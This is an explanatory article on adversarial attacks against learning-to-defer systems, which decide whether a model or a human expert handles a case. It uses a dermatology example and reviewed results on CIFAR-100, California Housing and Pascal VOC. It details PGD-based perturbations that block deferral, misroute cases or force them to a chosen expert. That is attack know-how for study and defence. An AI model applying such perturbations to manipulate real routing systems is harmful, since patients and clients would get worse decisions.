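# Adversarial attacks on learning-to-defer systems

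## How a system learns to hand off cases, and what an attacker can change

In learning to defer, a machine learning system learns to decide, case by case, whether a model or an expert answers. The expert is usually a person, such as a doctor, a judge or a content moderator, but can also be a larger and more expensive model. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed the method in *Predict Responsibly* as an extension of rejection learning, in which a classifier may decline to answer when its confidence is low.

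An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning system fail. An attacker can only aim for a wrong answer from an ordinary classifier, but in a system that defers, the attacker can also change who answers. Research on this second weakness is recent. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) describe *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* as the first comprehensive study of it for systems whose model and experts are already fixed. Largely the same group wrote a follow-up on jointly trained systems.

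### Agents, costs and the rejector

Take a clinic that photographs skin lesions. A model classifies each photograph as melanoma or benign, and a dermatologist can examine the case too, at a price. The model and the dermatologist are the two agents, an agent being anything that can answer a case. Each agent has a cost on each case. In classification the usual choice is one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one, and an expert's cost also includes a consultation fee, written β:

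cost of the model: c₀ = 1 if the model is wrong, otherwise 0

cost of the dermatologist: c₁ = (1 if the dermatologist is wrong, otherwise 0) + β

The rejector is a function that scores the agents for each input and sends the case to the agent with the highest score. The deferral loss is the cost of the agent that receives the case.

Suppose that on a certain kind of photograph the model errs 27% of the time and the dermatologist 15%, and that the clinic sets β, the fee for a consultation, at 0.05, so that twenty consultations count as much as one misdiagnosis. The expected loss is 0.27 for the model and 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 for the dermatologist, so the case should go to the dermatologist. If β were 0.15, the dermatologist's expected loss would be 0.30, and the model should keep the case.

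*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the general rule that, without a fee, the best possible system defers when the probability of the most likely class is no higher than the probability that the expert is right. A fee is subtracted from the expert's probability of being right. Learning to defer differs from rejection learning because its rule depends on both the model and the expert. In a medical example from Madras and colleagues, a model that detects unpigmented melanoma badly should still answer if the doctor detects it even worse. They also prove that rejection learning is the special case in which the expert's loss is the same on every example.

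The expert may know things that are not in the photograph. The dermatologist can feel the lesion, ask about its history or order a test. Both papers allow for such side information, which matters for attacks because altering the image file does not change what the dermatologist can learn directly from the patient.

### Training together or in sequence

A one-stage system trains the predictor and the deferral rule together. Mozannar and Sontag do this by adding a "defer" output to an ordinary classifier and treating it as another class alongside the diagnoses. With K classes and J experts, the network produces K + J scores, and the highest score determines whether the system hands off the case and, if not, what it answers.

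The argument for joint training rests on a toy case with two groups of people. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly. A linear classifier can separate the classes in the smaller group but not in the larger one. If the classifier is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and will probably separate the classes in neither. If it is trained together with the rejector, it can specialise in the smaller group while the rejector sends the larger one to the expert, and the pair reaches the lowest possible error.

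A two-stage system has its model and experts fixed first, and only then does the rejector learn. Mao, Mohri and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, motivate this order by expense: a predictor such as a large language model often exists already, and retraining it along with a deferral function could take weeks or months. (Madras and colleagues also speak of two stages, but they mean the order of decisions at run time, model first and person second.)

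A one-stage classifier uses the same list of scores to make the diagnosis and to decide whether to hand off the case, so a perturbation to the image shifts all the scores. In a two-stage system, a separate function called the rejector decides whether to hand off, so an attacker can target it without changing the model's diagnosis.

### Why training uses a surrogate loss

As the dermatologist's score rises, the deferral loss stays at its value for using the model until the two scores cross, then jumps to its value for deferring to the dermatologist. The slope is zero everywhere else, so it gives gradient-based training no direction, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) note that minimising the loss directly is intractable for most families of functions. Training therefore minimises a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

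The surrogate that Montreuil and colleagues attack in two-stage systems shows how the stand-in works. In its logistic version, a softmax turns the agents' scores into shares p₀ and p₁ that add up to one. Each agent then contributes a term −log p, which is small when its share is large, and the weight on that term is the sum of the *other* agents' costs. With one model and one dermatologist:

surrogate = c₀ · (−log p₁) + c₁ · (−log p₀)

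Training raises the dermatologist's share when the model is wrong (c₀ = 1), and raises the model's share when the dermatologist is wrong or charges a fee. Over the photographs in the example, the weights average 0.27 for the dermatologist's share and 0.20 for the model's. The sum is smallest when the shares are in the same ratio, which makes them 0.57 and 0.43. The dermatologist's score is then higher by ln(0.27/0.20), or 0.30, so the case correctly goes to the dermatologist.

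The one-stage surrogate of Mozannar and Sontag is similar. It adds a second cross-entropy term on the "defer" output to the ordinary cross-entropy on the true class whenever the expert is right. If the photographs are benign 73 times in 100 and the dermatologist is right 85 times, the loss is lowest when the system gives 0.39 to benign, 0.15 to melanoma and 0.46 to deferral, so it defers. Versions with a fee weight the expert's term by one minus the expert's cost, which combines error and fee, so the weight would be negative when an expert who charges is wrong. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* by rescaling the cost. With a fee of 0.05, a wrong dermatologist then costs exactly one and a right one costs 0.05/1.05, about 0.048.

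A surrogate loss is useful only if minimizing it also minimizes the true loss, a property called consistency. The basic form, Bayes-consistency, assumes a search over all measurable functions, but Mao and colleagues object that no family of networks used in practice contains them all. They prefer H-consistency bounds, which hold for a given family H and limit the gap between the true loss and its minimum based on the same gap for the surrogate. These bounds can be loose. With the logistic loss, the first stage's excess classification error is at most the square root of twice the surrogate gap, provided certain approximation terms vanish. A surrogate gap of 0.01 then guarantees only that the excess error is at most about 0.14.

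Even a perfect guarantee of this sort concerns the average over ordinary inputs, so it does not cover a particular photograph that somebody has slightly altered. Good training also does not make the rejector's lead large. In the example, the surrogate's exact minimum produces the lead of 0.30, because two agents with similar expected costs should get similar scores.

### The perturbation budget and the flip

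An attacker who could replace the whole photograph would not need subtle changes, so researchers set a perturbation budget. This is the largest change the attacker may make, written as the radius of a ball around the input. For images, it is usually measured as the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, which a human viewer will often miss.

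Call the dermatologist's score minus the model's score the margin. It stands at 0.3. Near the photograph the margin behaves roughly like a linear function of the pixels, and its gradient lists how strongly it responds to each of them. To lower it as far as the budget allows, the attacker moves every pixel value by the full 8/255, down where the gradient is positive and up where it is negative. All these small effects then add up, and the total equals the budget times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which mathematicians call its L1 norm. If that norm is 12, the margin can fall by

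12 × 8/255 = 0.376

and 0.3 − 0.376 is −0.076. The model now has the higher score and keeps the case. A change of 7/255 would have been enough (12 × 7/255 = 0.329), while 6/255 would have fallen just short.

A norm of 12 is possible even if no pixel matters much, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which makes the average response per value only 0.00008. If the gradient were spread evenly, randomly changing each value up or down by 8/255 would typically shift the margin by only about 0.001, since most of the effects would cancel. The attacker chooses the changes so that their effects all shift the margin in the same direction. Whether this near-linear behaviour is the real cause of adversarial examples remains open. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, list it as one of several proposals, alongside the ideas that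 such examples are inevitable in some high-dimensional settings and that networks rely on features that predict well but break easily.

Real networks are nonlinear, so a single gradient step can miss. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several smaller steps. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of a chosen loss with respect to the pixels, moves each pixel value slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and projects any value outside the budget back to its edge. In the linear example, steps of 2/255 reduce the margin from 0.300 to 0.206, 0.112, 0.018 and finally −0.076. The choice of loss determines the attack's goal. An untargeted attack raises the system's loss by any route, while a targeted attack forces a particular outcome, such as the selection of a given agent. Both need a usable gradient, and the surrogate that makes training possible also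 provides one for the attack.

PGD can find harmful perturbations but cannot show that none exist. When it fails, a better search may still succeed, so the loss measured under PGD is a lower bound on the worst loss an attacker could cause.

### Three ways to do harm

*Missed deferral.* Suppose the photograph shows a melanoma that the model takes for benign but the dermatologist would recognise. Before the attack, the system defers to the dermatologist and the deferral loss is the fee, 0.05. After the attack, the system keeps the model's answer, the loss rises to 1, and the patient goes home. The attacker does not have to change the model's diagnosis, which was already wrong, but only to prevent the hand-off. In the two-stage attacks of Montreuil and colleagues, only the rejector receives the altered image, while the agents' answers and costs stay at their values for the clean one.

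The damage from such an attack depends on what the attacker knows. Sending every photograph of this kind to the model instead of the dermatologist raises the expected cost only from 0.20 to 0.27, because the model is usually right about them too. An attacker who can tell which ones the model gets wrong and the dermatologist gets right raises the cost by 0.95 on each.

*Misrouting* means sending a case to any agent other than the best one for it. It becomes a separate harm when there are several experts. Suppose the clinic also employs a general practitioner who errs on 35 of 100 such photographs and charges 0.02. An attacker who diverts a case from the dermatologist to the practitioner raises its expected cost from 0.20 to 0.37, which is worse than if the model had kept it. A manager who monitors only the share of cases that go to people would not notice, because that share stays the same.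 Montreuil and colleagues note that where experts are paid per query, an attacker could also profit by steering cases towards an affiliated expert and splitting the proceeds.

*Needless deferral.* The system sends a case to an expert although the model would have done at least as well. On a plain mole that both agents misjudge once in 100 times, the attacker adds only the fee of 0.05 to the loss. The attack becomes dangerous when it causes many such deferrals. If the clinic takes 1,000 photographs a day and normally defers 50, an attack that raises this to 250 adds 200 fees, or 10 units of loss, whether the dermatologist can read 250 photographs in a day or only 60. The standard loss adds the same fee for every consultation, so it doesn't account for queues, fatigue or patients who wait too long.

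In jointly trained systems, the attacker can also change the diagnosis itself, as in an ordinary adversarial attack. *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists misclassification alongside obstructed and unnecessary deferral.

### An attack as the worst case of distribution shift

Systems also fail without an attacker. When a second clinic buys a different camera and the light changes, the photographs no longer follow the distribution on which the rejector was trained. This distribution shift resembles an attack because both change the inputs, so a defence against one might help with the other. But a natural shift gives the system only one new distribution, which nobody chose to exploit its weaknesses. If the new camera brightens every pixel by 8/255, for example, the positive and negative parts of the margin's gradient largely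 cancel, so the margin changes little. An attacker instead picks the distribution within reach on which the system does worst.

Defining "within reach" requires a distance between distributions. If a distribution over images is pictured as a heap of sand, the infinity-Wasserstein distance between two heaps is the smallest radius that allows the first to be reshaped into the second without moving any grain farther than that radius. Ordinary Wasserstein distances limit an average over the grains instead, so a few grains may move far if most stay put.

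With this distance, and with ε for the perturbation budget, the following equality holds:

average over cases of [the worst loss at any image within ε of the original] = the worst, over all distributions within ε, of [the average loss]

The left side is the loss under the strongest possible attack, and the right side is the loss under the most damaging shift within ε. A shift is "within ε" if each label keeps its share of the cases and the distribution of images for each label moves by an infinity-Wasserstein distance of at most ε.

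Pydi and Jog prove the equality by turning each kind of adversary into the other. An attacker who moves every image by at most ε produces a new distribution within ε of the old one. Conversely, for any distribution within ε, the new images can be paired with originals no more than ε away, and an attacker can make those changes image by image. The connection is older than this proof, and the survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) credits Staib and Jegelka, among others, with the view that robustness to shifted distributions generalises robustness to adversarial examples. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) concludes that adversarial training, in which a model learns on attacked inputs, amounts to training against the worst distribution within ε of the original.

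The conditions are mild, but they are needed because the worst loss in a ball is not always a function that can be averaged. Pydi and Jog's later paper, *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022), shows that for inputs in ordinary Euclidean space, the loss only has to be Lebesgue measurable in the input, which is true of any loss computed by a network. More general spaces require a somewhat stronger property. If the loss also takes the higher value wherever it jumps, a worst distribution exists, and moving each image by a fixed rule produces it. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) states a version for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. The clinic's deferral loss qualifies because it takes only the values 0, 1, 0.05 and 1.05.

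None of these papers covers deferral, but their result extends to it if we give each photograph a composite label that combines the true diagnosis, the model's answer and the dermatologist's answer. The set of labels is finite, with eight combinations, and all three parts stay fixed while the attacker changes the pixels, as in the two-stage attack.

An example with two photographs illustrates the equality. Each photograph makes up half of the cases and shows a melanoma that the model misses and the dermatologist catches. The margin is 0.30 for the first photograph and 0.45 for the second, and its gradient has an L1 norm of 12 for both.

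- Attack each photograph separately with a budget of 8/255. The first margin can fall by 0.376 and flips, so its loss is 1. The second stays positive, so its loss is 0.05. The average is 0.525.
- Now look for the worst distribution within 8/255. It moves the first half of the sand across the boundary and can do nothing useful with the second half, which would have to travel 9.6/255. The average loss is again 0.525.

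If the limit applied to the average distance, both halves could cross, because the distances they need, 6.4/255 and 9.6/255, average just under 8/255. The loss would then rise to 1. This agrees with Pydi and Jog's corollary that the other Wasserstein balls of the same radius always give at least as large a loss.

A system that withstands every attack within the budget therefore also withstands every shift that keeps each image within it. The guarantee is weaker if a shift is limited only in how far it moves images on average. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) bounds the probability of failure after such a shift by the probability of failure under attack plus μ/R, where μ is the size of the shift and R is the radius of the attack. If the new camera moves photographs by 1/255 on average and the clinic has a bound for attacks of 8/255, the extra term is 1/8, or 12.5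 percentage points, which is a lot to add to a medical error rate. These bounds also require the true worst case, and PGD gives only a lower limit on it. Good results at a dozen new clinics don't show that a system withstands attacks, because they test only a dozen shifts within the budget, and none of these need be close to the worst one.

Much of what changes in a real clinic also lies outside the ball:

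- A disease that was absent from the training data brings a new label, and no movement of old photographs creates it.
- A revision of the diagnostic criteria changes the right answer while every pixel stays where it was.
- A change in how common melanoma is breaks the condition that labels keep their shares. For a system that errs on 30% of melanomas and 2% of benign moles, a rise in the share of melanomas from 5% to 20% lifts the error rate from 3.4% to 7.6% with no change to either group of images.
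- The experts change too. Dang and colleagues point out that clinicians work in shifts and that their accuracy may decline with fatigue, whereas the equality holds the dermatologist's answers fixed.

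## Attacks on a rejector trained after the model and experts

Montreuil and colleagues define an untargeted and a targeted attack on the rejector of a two-stage system. Both use the rejector's training loss, so the formulas below closely resemble the surrogate in the clinic example.

### The aggregated cost

In that surrogate, the weight on an agent's share was the sum of the other agents' costs. Montreuil and colleagues call this weight the aggregated cost and write it τ. For agent j,

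τⱼ = the sum of the costs cᵢ of every agent i except j

An agent has a high aggregated cost when the alternatives to it are bad. This measure turns routing into ordinary classification, with the agents as the classes. Suppose the clinic has a model, a dermatologist and a general practitioner, no agent charges a fee, and only the dermatologist is right about a certain photograph. The costs are 1 for the model, 0 for the dermatologist and 1 for the practitioner, so the aggregated costs are 1, 2 and 1, respectively.

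If the system incurs the aggregated cost of each agent it does not choose, its total is 1 + 1 = 2 when it chooses the dermatologist and 2 + 1 = 3 when it chooses the model or the practitioner. Subtracting 2 from each total gives 0, 1 and 1, the original costs of the dermatologist, the model and the practitioner. The 2 is the sum of all the agents' costs multiplied by the number of experts minus one, and it does not depend on the rejector's choice.

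The deferral loss is therefore a weighted count of the agents not chosen, plus a constant. The logistic surrogate replaces the indicator that agent j was not chosen with −log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the softmax output for agent j. The attack definitions allow a family of surrogates, but the undefended systems in the experiments all use the logistic one.

### The untargeted attack

The attacker searches the ball of radius ε around the image x for the altered image x′ that makes the surrogate as large as possible:

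maximise over x′: the sum over all agents j of τⱼ · (−log pⱼ(x′))

With one model and one dermatologist, τ₀ = c₁ and τ₁ = c₀. Suppose the model is wrong (c₀ = 1), the dermatologist is right, and consulting them is free (c₁ = 0). The term for the model's share then has weight τ₀ = 0, so only −log p₁ remains. The attacker can raise this term only by lowering p₁, the dermatologist's share, so the attack lowers the margin until the model keeps the case, which is a missed deferral.

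In the earlier example, an attack with a budget of 8/255 lowered the margin from 0.3 to −0.076. The remaining term equals log(1 + e^(−margin)), so it rises from 0.554 to 0.732, passing log 2 (about 0.693) when the two scores cross. This increase of 0.178 is enough to change the deferral loss from 0 to 1.

If the model is right and the dermatologist is wrong, the weights swap and the sum becomes −log p₀. The same formula then pushes the case away from the model, causing a needless deferral to the dermatologist. The attacker does not have to choose between the two harms, because the costs set the direction for each image. But computing these costs requires the true diagnosis and both agents' answers.

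When both agents are right and neither charges a fee, both weights are zero and the attacker has nothing to gain. When both are wrong, the two weights are equal and the sum is smallest where the scores tie, so the attack increases the size of the margin without changing its sign, and the system's error stays the same. When only the dermatologist is right, the clinic's fee of 0.05 adds a small weight to the model's share, which doesn't change the direction of the attack at a margin of 0.3.

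With a second expert, the objective becomes less reliable. Take the photograph that only the dermatologist gets right, with aggregated costs of 1, 2 and 1, and suppose the rejector gives her a share of 0.6 and the other two agents 0.2 each. The objective is then

2 · (−log 0.6) + 2 · (−log 0.2) = 4.24

If the dermatologist's share grows to 0.8 and the others shrink to 0.1 each, the objective rises to 5.05, even though the routing is more firmly correct than before. A successful attack that gave the model 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each would reach 5.34. But if the scores can move freely, a search that increases the objective in small steps from the starting point first moves towards the harmless solution.

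The slope of the objective explains this behaviour. As agent j's score rises, the objective changes at the rate T · pⱼ − τⱼ, where T is the sum of all the aggregated costs. If exactly one agent is right and there are no fees, this rate changes sign for that agent when its share pⱼ is 1/J, where J is the number of experts. The attack lowers the agent's score when its share is below 1/J and raises it when the share is above 1/J. With one expert the threshold is 1, which no share reaches, so the problem cannot arise. With three experts it is one third. An untargeted attack on a system with several experts can therefore fail to cause damage that was within its budget.

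### The targeted attack

To send a case to a chosen agent t, the attacker looks for the altered image that makes the loss for this agent as small as possible:

minimise over x′: τₜ · (−log pₜ(x′))

The weight τₜ is the sum of the other agents' costs on the clean image, so changing the pixels does not change it. Multiplying a function by a positive constant does not move its minimum, so the weight does not affect which perturbation is best, and the attacker makes the target's share pₜ as large as the budget allows. If the target is the model and the margin again falls from 0.3 to −0.076, the model's share p₀ rises from 0.43 to 0.52 and −log p₀ falls from 0.854 to 0.656.

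Without the weight, the attacker needs only the rejector and the name of the target, not the true diagnosis or anyone's answers. Dropping the weight also removes a flaw in the formula. If all the other agents are right and have no consultation cost, τₜ is zero, so every altered image scores the same and the search has no gradient to follow. In a clinic with one model and one free dermatologist, the weight for forcing a case to the model is the dermatologist's cost, which is zero whenever she is right. The formula as written would therefore not attack the photographs on which a missed deferral does harm.

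Montreuil and colleagues suggest that an attacker might use the targeted attack to split consultation fees with an affiliated expert. Such an attacker isn't trying to cause wrong answers and may prefer to avoid them, since a sudden drop in accuracy would attract attention.

### Three undefended systems

The largest set of results comes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The model is a ResNet-4, a very small image network, and the rejector has the same architecture and learns by the two-stage method of Mao and colleagues. The three experts are simulated. Each gives the right answer with probability 0.94 on its assigned classes and picks a class uniformly at random on all others. Expert M₁ has 58 classes, M₂ has 47 and M₃ has 5, with some overlap. Montreuil and colleagues measured their accuracies as 53.9%, 45.1% and 5.8%. They deliberately included M₃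 as a weak expert and assumed that the attacker knows it is weak.

This experiment adds no penalty for consulting an expert. A wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, whether the model or an expert gives it, so needless deferrals do not affect the results when the model and the expert are both right.

The paper also proposes a training method meant to make the rejector harder to move. That training uses a budget of 8/255 per pixel value and 40 PGD steps, and the test attacks presumably use the same settings. Each step is one fortieth of the budget, so a pixel value reaches the limit only if all 40 steps move it in the same direction. A search with longer steps could change direction and still use the whole budget, so these attacks may understate what an attacker could do.

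The second system predicts median house prices from the California Housing data. The model was trained on the whole state, and each expert is a small network trained on one region: M₁ on the south (below latitude 36), M₂ on the centre (36 to 38.5) and M₃ on the smaller northern part. The measure is root mean square error (RMSE), where lower is better. The attacker may change each feature by up to 25% of the variance of the features, in 10 steps. If the features have unit variance, this is a quarter of a standard deviation, which for latitude is about half a degree, or nearly 60 kilometres. A change of this size is noticeable, unlike a change of 8/255 in a photograph, which might be invisible.

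The third system detects objects in the Pascal VOC photographs, where an agent has to name each object and draw a box around it. The undefended version comes from *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2025), which combines the classification and the regression in a single deferral decision. One expert (M₁) learned only from images of animals and the other (M₂) only from images of vehicles. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 here and increases with correct labels and accurate boxes. The paper on attacks writes an agent's cost as its mAP, which must be shorthand for something like one minus mAP, because a cost has to fall when the detector improves. The budget is again 8/255, with 20 steps.

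The following table gives the undefended systems' average results over four trials. The numbers in brackets are each agent's results when it answers every case alone.

| | CIFAR-100, accuracy in % | California Housing, RMSE | Pascal VOC, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8 | 0.17 | 44.4 |
| Untargeted attack | 17.2 | 0.29 | 9.7 |
| Forced to the model | 61.1 (61.0) | 0.19 (0.27) | 39.5 (39.5) |
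| Forced to M₁ | 54.4 (53.9) | 0.40 (1.23) | 17.4 (17.2) |
| Forced to M₂ | 45.4 (45.1) | 0.21 (1.85) | 20.4 (20.0) |
| Forced to M₃ | 13.4 (5.8) | 0.41 (0.91) | no third expert |

### How far the attacks reached

On CIFAR-100, forcing cases to the model, M₁ or M₂ brings the system's accuracy to within half a point of that agent's own accuracy. The simplest explanation is that the attack redirected nearly every image. If accuracy on the remaining images stayed at the normal 72.8%, the attack redirected about 97% of images when it targeted M₁ and about 99% when it targeted M₂ or the model. Montreuil and colleagues name overloaded experts among the dangers of such attacks. They report accuracy rather than workload, but an attack that can send almost all the images to one expert could flood that expert with cases.

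The same estimate for M₃ gives 89%. The rejector has learned that M₃ is useful for only five classes, so on most photographs M₃'s score probably starts far below the top agent's, and the attack has to raise it further. Even so, accuracy falls by 59.4 points. Much of this drop comes from including an expert who is wrong 94% of the time. Among the other agents, the worst result of forced deferral is 45.4% accuracy. A clinic would be unlikely to employ a doctor that poor for general diagnosis, but it might well employ a specialist in a few rare conditions, who would perform much like M₃ if all the ordinary cases were sent to her.

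An attacker who wants only the extra fees could do far less damage. Sending every image to M₁ lowers accuracy by 18.4 points, but diverting every tenth image would lower it by about 1.9 points if these images resembled the rest. A clinic that watches only its overall error rate could easily mistake this drop for ordinary variation.

On CIFAR-100, the untargeted attack does less harm than forcing every image to M₃, although it may use any route and so should be the most harmful. It leaves 17.2% accuracy, compared with 13.4%. An attacker who could send each image to any agent would do better than both, because the system would then be right only on images that all four agents get right, and M₃ alone limits these to 5.8%. The turning point in the untargeted objective may explain some of the shortfall, because an attack on a system with three experts can strengthen a correct decision instead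 of overturning it. This cannot have happened on most images, since accuracy still fell by 55.6 points.

On Pascal VOC, the untargeted attack does achieve its purpose, reducing the score to 9.7, below all three forced results and every agent's own score. An attack that targets the vehicle expert still gives that expert the photographs of vehicles, which it handles well. The untargeted attack can send vehicles to the animal expert and animals to the vehicle expert, and the two together then do worse than either alone.

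The results on California Housing are harder to interpret. Sending every district to M₁ would have raised the error to 1.23, but the attack raised it only to 0.40. For M₂, the error reached 0.21, compared with a possible 1.85. If the redirected districts had each expert's average squared error and the others kept their normal one, diverting about 9% of the districts to M₁, 17% to M₃ or less than 1% to M₂ would be enough to produce the reported figures. The true shares could be higher. Changing a district's latitude by half a degree can move it across a nearby boundary but cannot make Los Angeles look like northern California, so the attack probably succeeds most often near the edge of an expert's region, where that expert's error is lower than its average.

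The untargeted attack, with a result of 0.29 on these data, also does less harm than forcing cases to M₁ or M₃. The paper gives the standard deviation of this result as 0.3, which is larger than the result, while the other deviations for the undefended system lie between 0.01 and 0.05. This may be a misprint for 0.03. If it is not, four trials give only a very imprecise estimate of the untargeted attack's average effect on the house-price data.

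### Why forcing cases to the model seems to cost so little

Forcing every CIFAR-100 image to the model lowers accuracy by only 11.7 points, and the same attack on Pascal VOC lowers mAP by 4.9 points, even though a missed deferral can be the most dangerous outcome in a clinic. The drops are this small because Montreuil and colleagues score each agent on its answer to the clean image, so the attack changes which agent answers but not what any agent answers. On CIFAR-100, the model alone reaches 61.0% and the option to defer raises this to 72.8%, so an attack that forces every case to the model can remove only that gain.

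The 11.7-point drop is also a net figure. When the model handles every image, the system gets wrong the images that only the expert would have classified correctly, but it gets right those that the rejector had wrongly sent to an expert. An attacker who altered only the images that the model gets wrong and the chosen expert gets right would cause the losses without the gains. Accuracy would then fall below 61.0%, unless the rejector had never wrongly sent an image to an expert.

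The scoring rule is exact for the simulated experts on CIFAR-100, because their answers depend only on the photograph's class and on chance, not on the pixels. It is an assumption for the model, because in a working system the model and the rejector would normally receive the same file. An alteration designed for the rejector might also mislead the model by accident, and an attacker could design it to mislead both. If the altered images reduced the model's accuracy from 61.0% to 40%, forced retention would lower the system's accuracy by 32.8 points instead of 11.7. The rule is also an assumption for the networks that act as experts on the other two data sets, because they read the input.

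Montreuil and colleagues give two reasons for attacking only the rejector. The first is that developers can usually defend each agent offline, before training the rejector. The second is that studying how well individual agents withstand attacks amounts to picking the most robust one, which is a different problem from protecting the allocation among them.

These reasons justify studying the rejector separately, which has the benefit that any fall in accuracy must come from the routing. However, they don't show that the answers would stay fixed outside the experiment. That would require a defence that makes the model answer every altered image just as it answers the clean one.

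Which agent is best also depends on how the agents respond to the altered image. Suppose the model diagnoses a clean photograph correctly but misdiagnoses the altered version, while the dermatologist, whose fee is 0.05, diagnoses both correctly. Scoring the agents on the clean image gives the model a loss of 0 and the dermatologist a loss of 0.05, so a rejector that defers the altered photograph to the dermatologist is counted as deferring needlessly. In a clinic where the model reads the altered file, the model's loss would be 1 and the same deferral would prevent a misdiagnosis.

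## Attacks when prediction and deferral are trained together

In a one-stage classifier, one altered photograph can change both the diagnosis and the decision to defer, whereas the two-stage attacks never changed the model's diagnosis. Montreuil and colleagues examine the one-stage case in a follow-up paper and propose separate training methods for classification and regression.

### One list of scores

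A one-stage classifier scores the experts alongside the classes, so it needs three outputs for two diagnoses and one dermatologist. The table gives invented scores for a photograph of a melanoma that the dermatologist would diagnose correctly, before and after an attacker alters the photograph to raise the "benign" score.

| Output | Score before | Change | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (correct) | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
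| Benign | 0.7 | +0.4 | 1.1 |
| Defer to the dermatologist | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.0 |

Before the attack, the system defers, the dermatologist finds the melanoma, and the deferral loss is the fee of 0.05. To make the system answer "benign", the attacker has to raise that output above all the others, including the deferral output. The same change therefore prevents deferral and produces the wrong diagnosis, and the loss rises to 1.

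Cancelling the deferral alone would have done no harm, because the classifier would have correctly answered "melanoma" and saved the fee. In a two-stage system whose model also recognises this melanoma, an attacker who can only change the rejector cannot hurt the patient. The one-stage attacker can, by making the system answer "benign". This takes a larger change than cancelling the deferral, because the benign output is 0.5 below the deferral output, while the melanoma output is only 0.2 below it.

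### The two attacks

The untargeted attacker looks within the perturbation budget for the altered image x′ that makes the system's training loss as large as possible. For a classifier, this is the one-stage surrogate with fees:

maximise over x′: −log p(true class) + the sum over all experts j of (1 − cⱼ) · (−log p(expert j))

Here p is an output's softmax share on the altered image and cⱼ is expert j's cost, which combines error and fee. In the example, the dermatologist is right and charges 0.05, so her term has a weight of 0.95. The attack in the table raises the sum from 1.93 to 2.29.

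This objective has a flaw that appeared in two-stage systems only with several experts, but here it can arise with just one. When the expert is right, the sum contains two good outcomes, and the attacker can increase it by favouring one at the other's expense. Suppose an alteration gives melanoma a share of 0.90 and leaves 0.05 for each of the other two outputs. The sum is then 2.95, compared with 2.29 for the successful attack, although the system now confidently answers "melanoma". A search that follows the objective's slope can reach such an alteration.

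In the targeted attack, the attacker picks any class or expert as the target outcome and minimizes its −log p. This objective omits the cost weight that could stall the two-stage search. In the table, the target is "benign", and its −log p falls from 1.39 to 0.97.

### A loss that counts every reachable outcome

A clinic would want to limit the damage from the worst single alteration of each photograph. Montreuil and colleagues train against a larger quantity, which adds up the costs of all the outcomes that an attacker could reach:

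loss = the sum over all outcomes j of (cost of j) × (1 if some image within the budget leads to j, otherwise 0)

For the melanoma photograph, the costs are 0 for "melanoma", 1 for "benign" and 0.05 for deferral. If the attacker can reach all three outcomes, their costs add up to a loss of 1.05, while the worst single alteration has a cost of 1. The difference grows with the number of classes. An image in a ten-class problem has nine wrong labels, so the loss can exceed 9. The loss is smallest when every image in the ball leads to the lowest-cost outcome.

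The surrogate gives each output the term −log p, weighted by the sum of the other outcomes' costs. For each output, the method searches separately for the altered image that makes this term largest and evaluates the term there. The training method for classification, RERM-C (regularised empirical risk minimisation), minimises the average of a smooth version of this surrogate, which penalises changes in score differences when the image is altered within the budget. It also adds a regulariser to discourage overly complex functions.

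Because of the separate searches, one pass through the data takes 1 + (outcomes × PGD steps) times as much computation as in ordinary training. With ten classes, three experts and ten PGD steps, the factor is 131. With 100 classes and the same experts and steps, it would be 1,031. A separate rejector for that larger problem chooses among only four agents, so its factor would be 41 by the same count.

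### What the guarantee covers

The paper's main theorem, a consistency result, states that a classifier's excess on the summed loss is at most log 2 (about 0.69) times its excess on the surrogate, apart from terms that vanish when the search covers all measurable functions. One condition is that for every image, the family contains a function whose scores stay at least ρ apart throughout the ball.

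With the exponential function that Montreuil and colleagues use in the surrogate, the stated bound fails on a small example. Suppose the dermatologist charges no fee but would miss a certain melanoma. The true loss is then 0 for answering "melanoma" and 1 for answering "benign" or deferring. The surrogate weights are 2 for melanoma, 1 for benign and 1 for deferral. Take ρ = 1 and a classifier whose three scores are constant throughout the ball and almost tied, with "benign" slightly highest. It always answers wrongly, so its excess on the true loss is 1. Its surrogate loss is 4 · log 3 = 4.39, and the lowest possible value, at shares of one half, one quarter and one quarter, is 4.16. The surrogate excess is therefore 0.24, and the theorem would imply that the true excess is at most 0.16.

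A weaker result still holds for an image where one outcome has the strictly lowest loss. As the surrogate's excess approaches zero, the shares at every point in the ball approach their best values, and the system then chooses that outcome throughout the ball. The rate is slower, as in the square-root bound for the ordinary logistic loss.

A second gap is between the surrogate in the theorem and the smooth version that RERM-C minimises. The proof that the smooth version is always at least as large as the surrogate requires a minimum weight on the stability penalty. On CIFAR-10, with 13 outcomes and ρ = 1, that minimum is √12, or about 3.5. The experiment used 0.002 for the parameter that seems to be this weight. If it is, the proof does not apply to the loss that the system minimised, and the evidence for the method is its test results.

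### Why regression needs a joint bound

In regression, the answer is a number, so the system cannot treat an expert as another class. It trains a predictor together with a separate rejector, which chooses between the predictor and the experts. The penalty for using the predictor is its error (such as the squared difference from the true value) times a constant, plus any fee.

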